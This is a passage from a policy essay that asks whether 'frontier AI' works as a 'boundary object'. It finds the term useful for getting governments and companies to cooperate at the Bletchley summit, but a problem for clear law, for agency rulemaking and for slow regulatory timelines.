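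Maas thinks an ambiguous term can still be useful. He observes, in writing about artificial general intelligence, that people can disagree about what "the environment" includes and still have an environmental policy. The same defence works for "frontier AI" as the name of a subject, but less well as a legal category, because environmental laws usually say which substances and activities they cover.

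A stronger argument is that looseness can be useful in itself. In *Institutional Ecology, "Translations" and Boundary Objects* (1989), the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer studied the early decades of a natural history museum at Berkeley. The museum relied on biologists, amateur collectors, trappers and university administrators, who wanted different things from it and never had to agree on a common purpose. Star and Griesemer used the term "boundary object" for the things that let these groups cooperate anyway, which were loose enough for each group to adapt and stable enough for everyone to recognise. The collectors' maps of California, for example, showed trails and campsites and the biologists' maps showed ecological zones, but both had the same outline of the state.

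In 2010 Star complained that people were calling anything with several meanings a "boundary object". She thought they should also look at how groups work with the object, moving between the loose version they share and the precise versions they make for themselves. "Frontier AI" meets this stricter test fairly well. Some of the July paper's authors would have preferred a different definition but still put their names to a common set of proposals. The Forum needed a membership rule and the British government needed an agenda, so each wrote its own version. At Bletchley Park the United States and the European Union both signed a declaration on frontier AI, although their own rules used other names and thresholds.

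A stricter definition could have made that cooperation harder. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have left officials at the summit with no existing model to discuss, and the danger-based definition would have required them to agree first on which models could be severely dangerous. With the looser term, governments could promise tests and a scientific report while they still disagreed about the danger.

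The summit could probably have used "advanced AI" instead of "frontier AI" with much the same results. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* favors "advanced AI" as a default because it is neutral and free of jargon, but notes that people would have to explain what they mean by it.

"Frontier AI" also connected fewer groups than the museum's maps and forms did. A trapper with no interest in evolution could record on a form where he had caught an animal, and the biologists could use what he wrote. The trade unions and rights groups that criticised the summit had no similar way to contribute, because their evidence was about hiring, lending and policing software, and none of the four definitions in the table covers ordinary software of that kind. The term helped governments, companies and researchers who were already talking to one another, but it gave these critics little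 reason to join them.

The term's looseness also confused public debate. In the autumn of 2023, one person could have said that no frontier model existed yet and another that millions of people were using one, and both could have cited a respectable definition. The choice of definition can affect policy even when everyone has the same facts. Maas cites research in which the definition of AI research determined which measures people used to compare countries, and so which country seemed to be ahead.

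Vagueness does more harm once somebody has to obey a rule. LawAI argues that a law on frontier models that didn't define the term would be unacceptably uncertain. Some companies would do more than the law required, to be safe, while others would break it without meaning to. The public would also suffer, from weaker protection and more lawsuits.

Legislators can keep a broad term if they let an agency fill in the details. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite an American pesticide law that defines "pest" to include any organism the head of the Environmental Protection Agency declares to be one. Courts can still object if the law doesn't clearly give the agency this power. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to three horsepower, and manufacturers sued because they thought a motor above one horsepower wasn't small. The department won, but LawAI thinks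 it would have a harder time today, since the Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

Slow rulemaking is a further problem. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite estimates from several agencies that making a rule takes between six months and more than four years, although small updates can be quicker. The Food and Drug Administration put its average at three and a half years. Under the Forum's present definition, a new model could qualify as frontier and then lose that status before a rule that took that long was ready.
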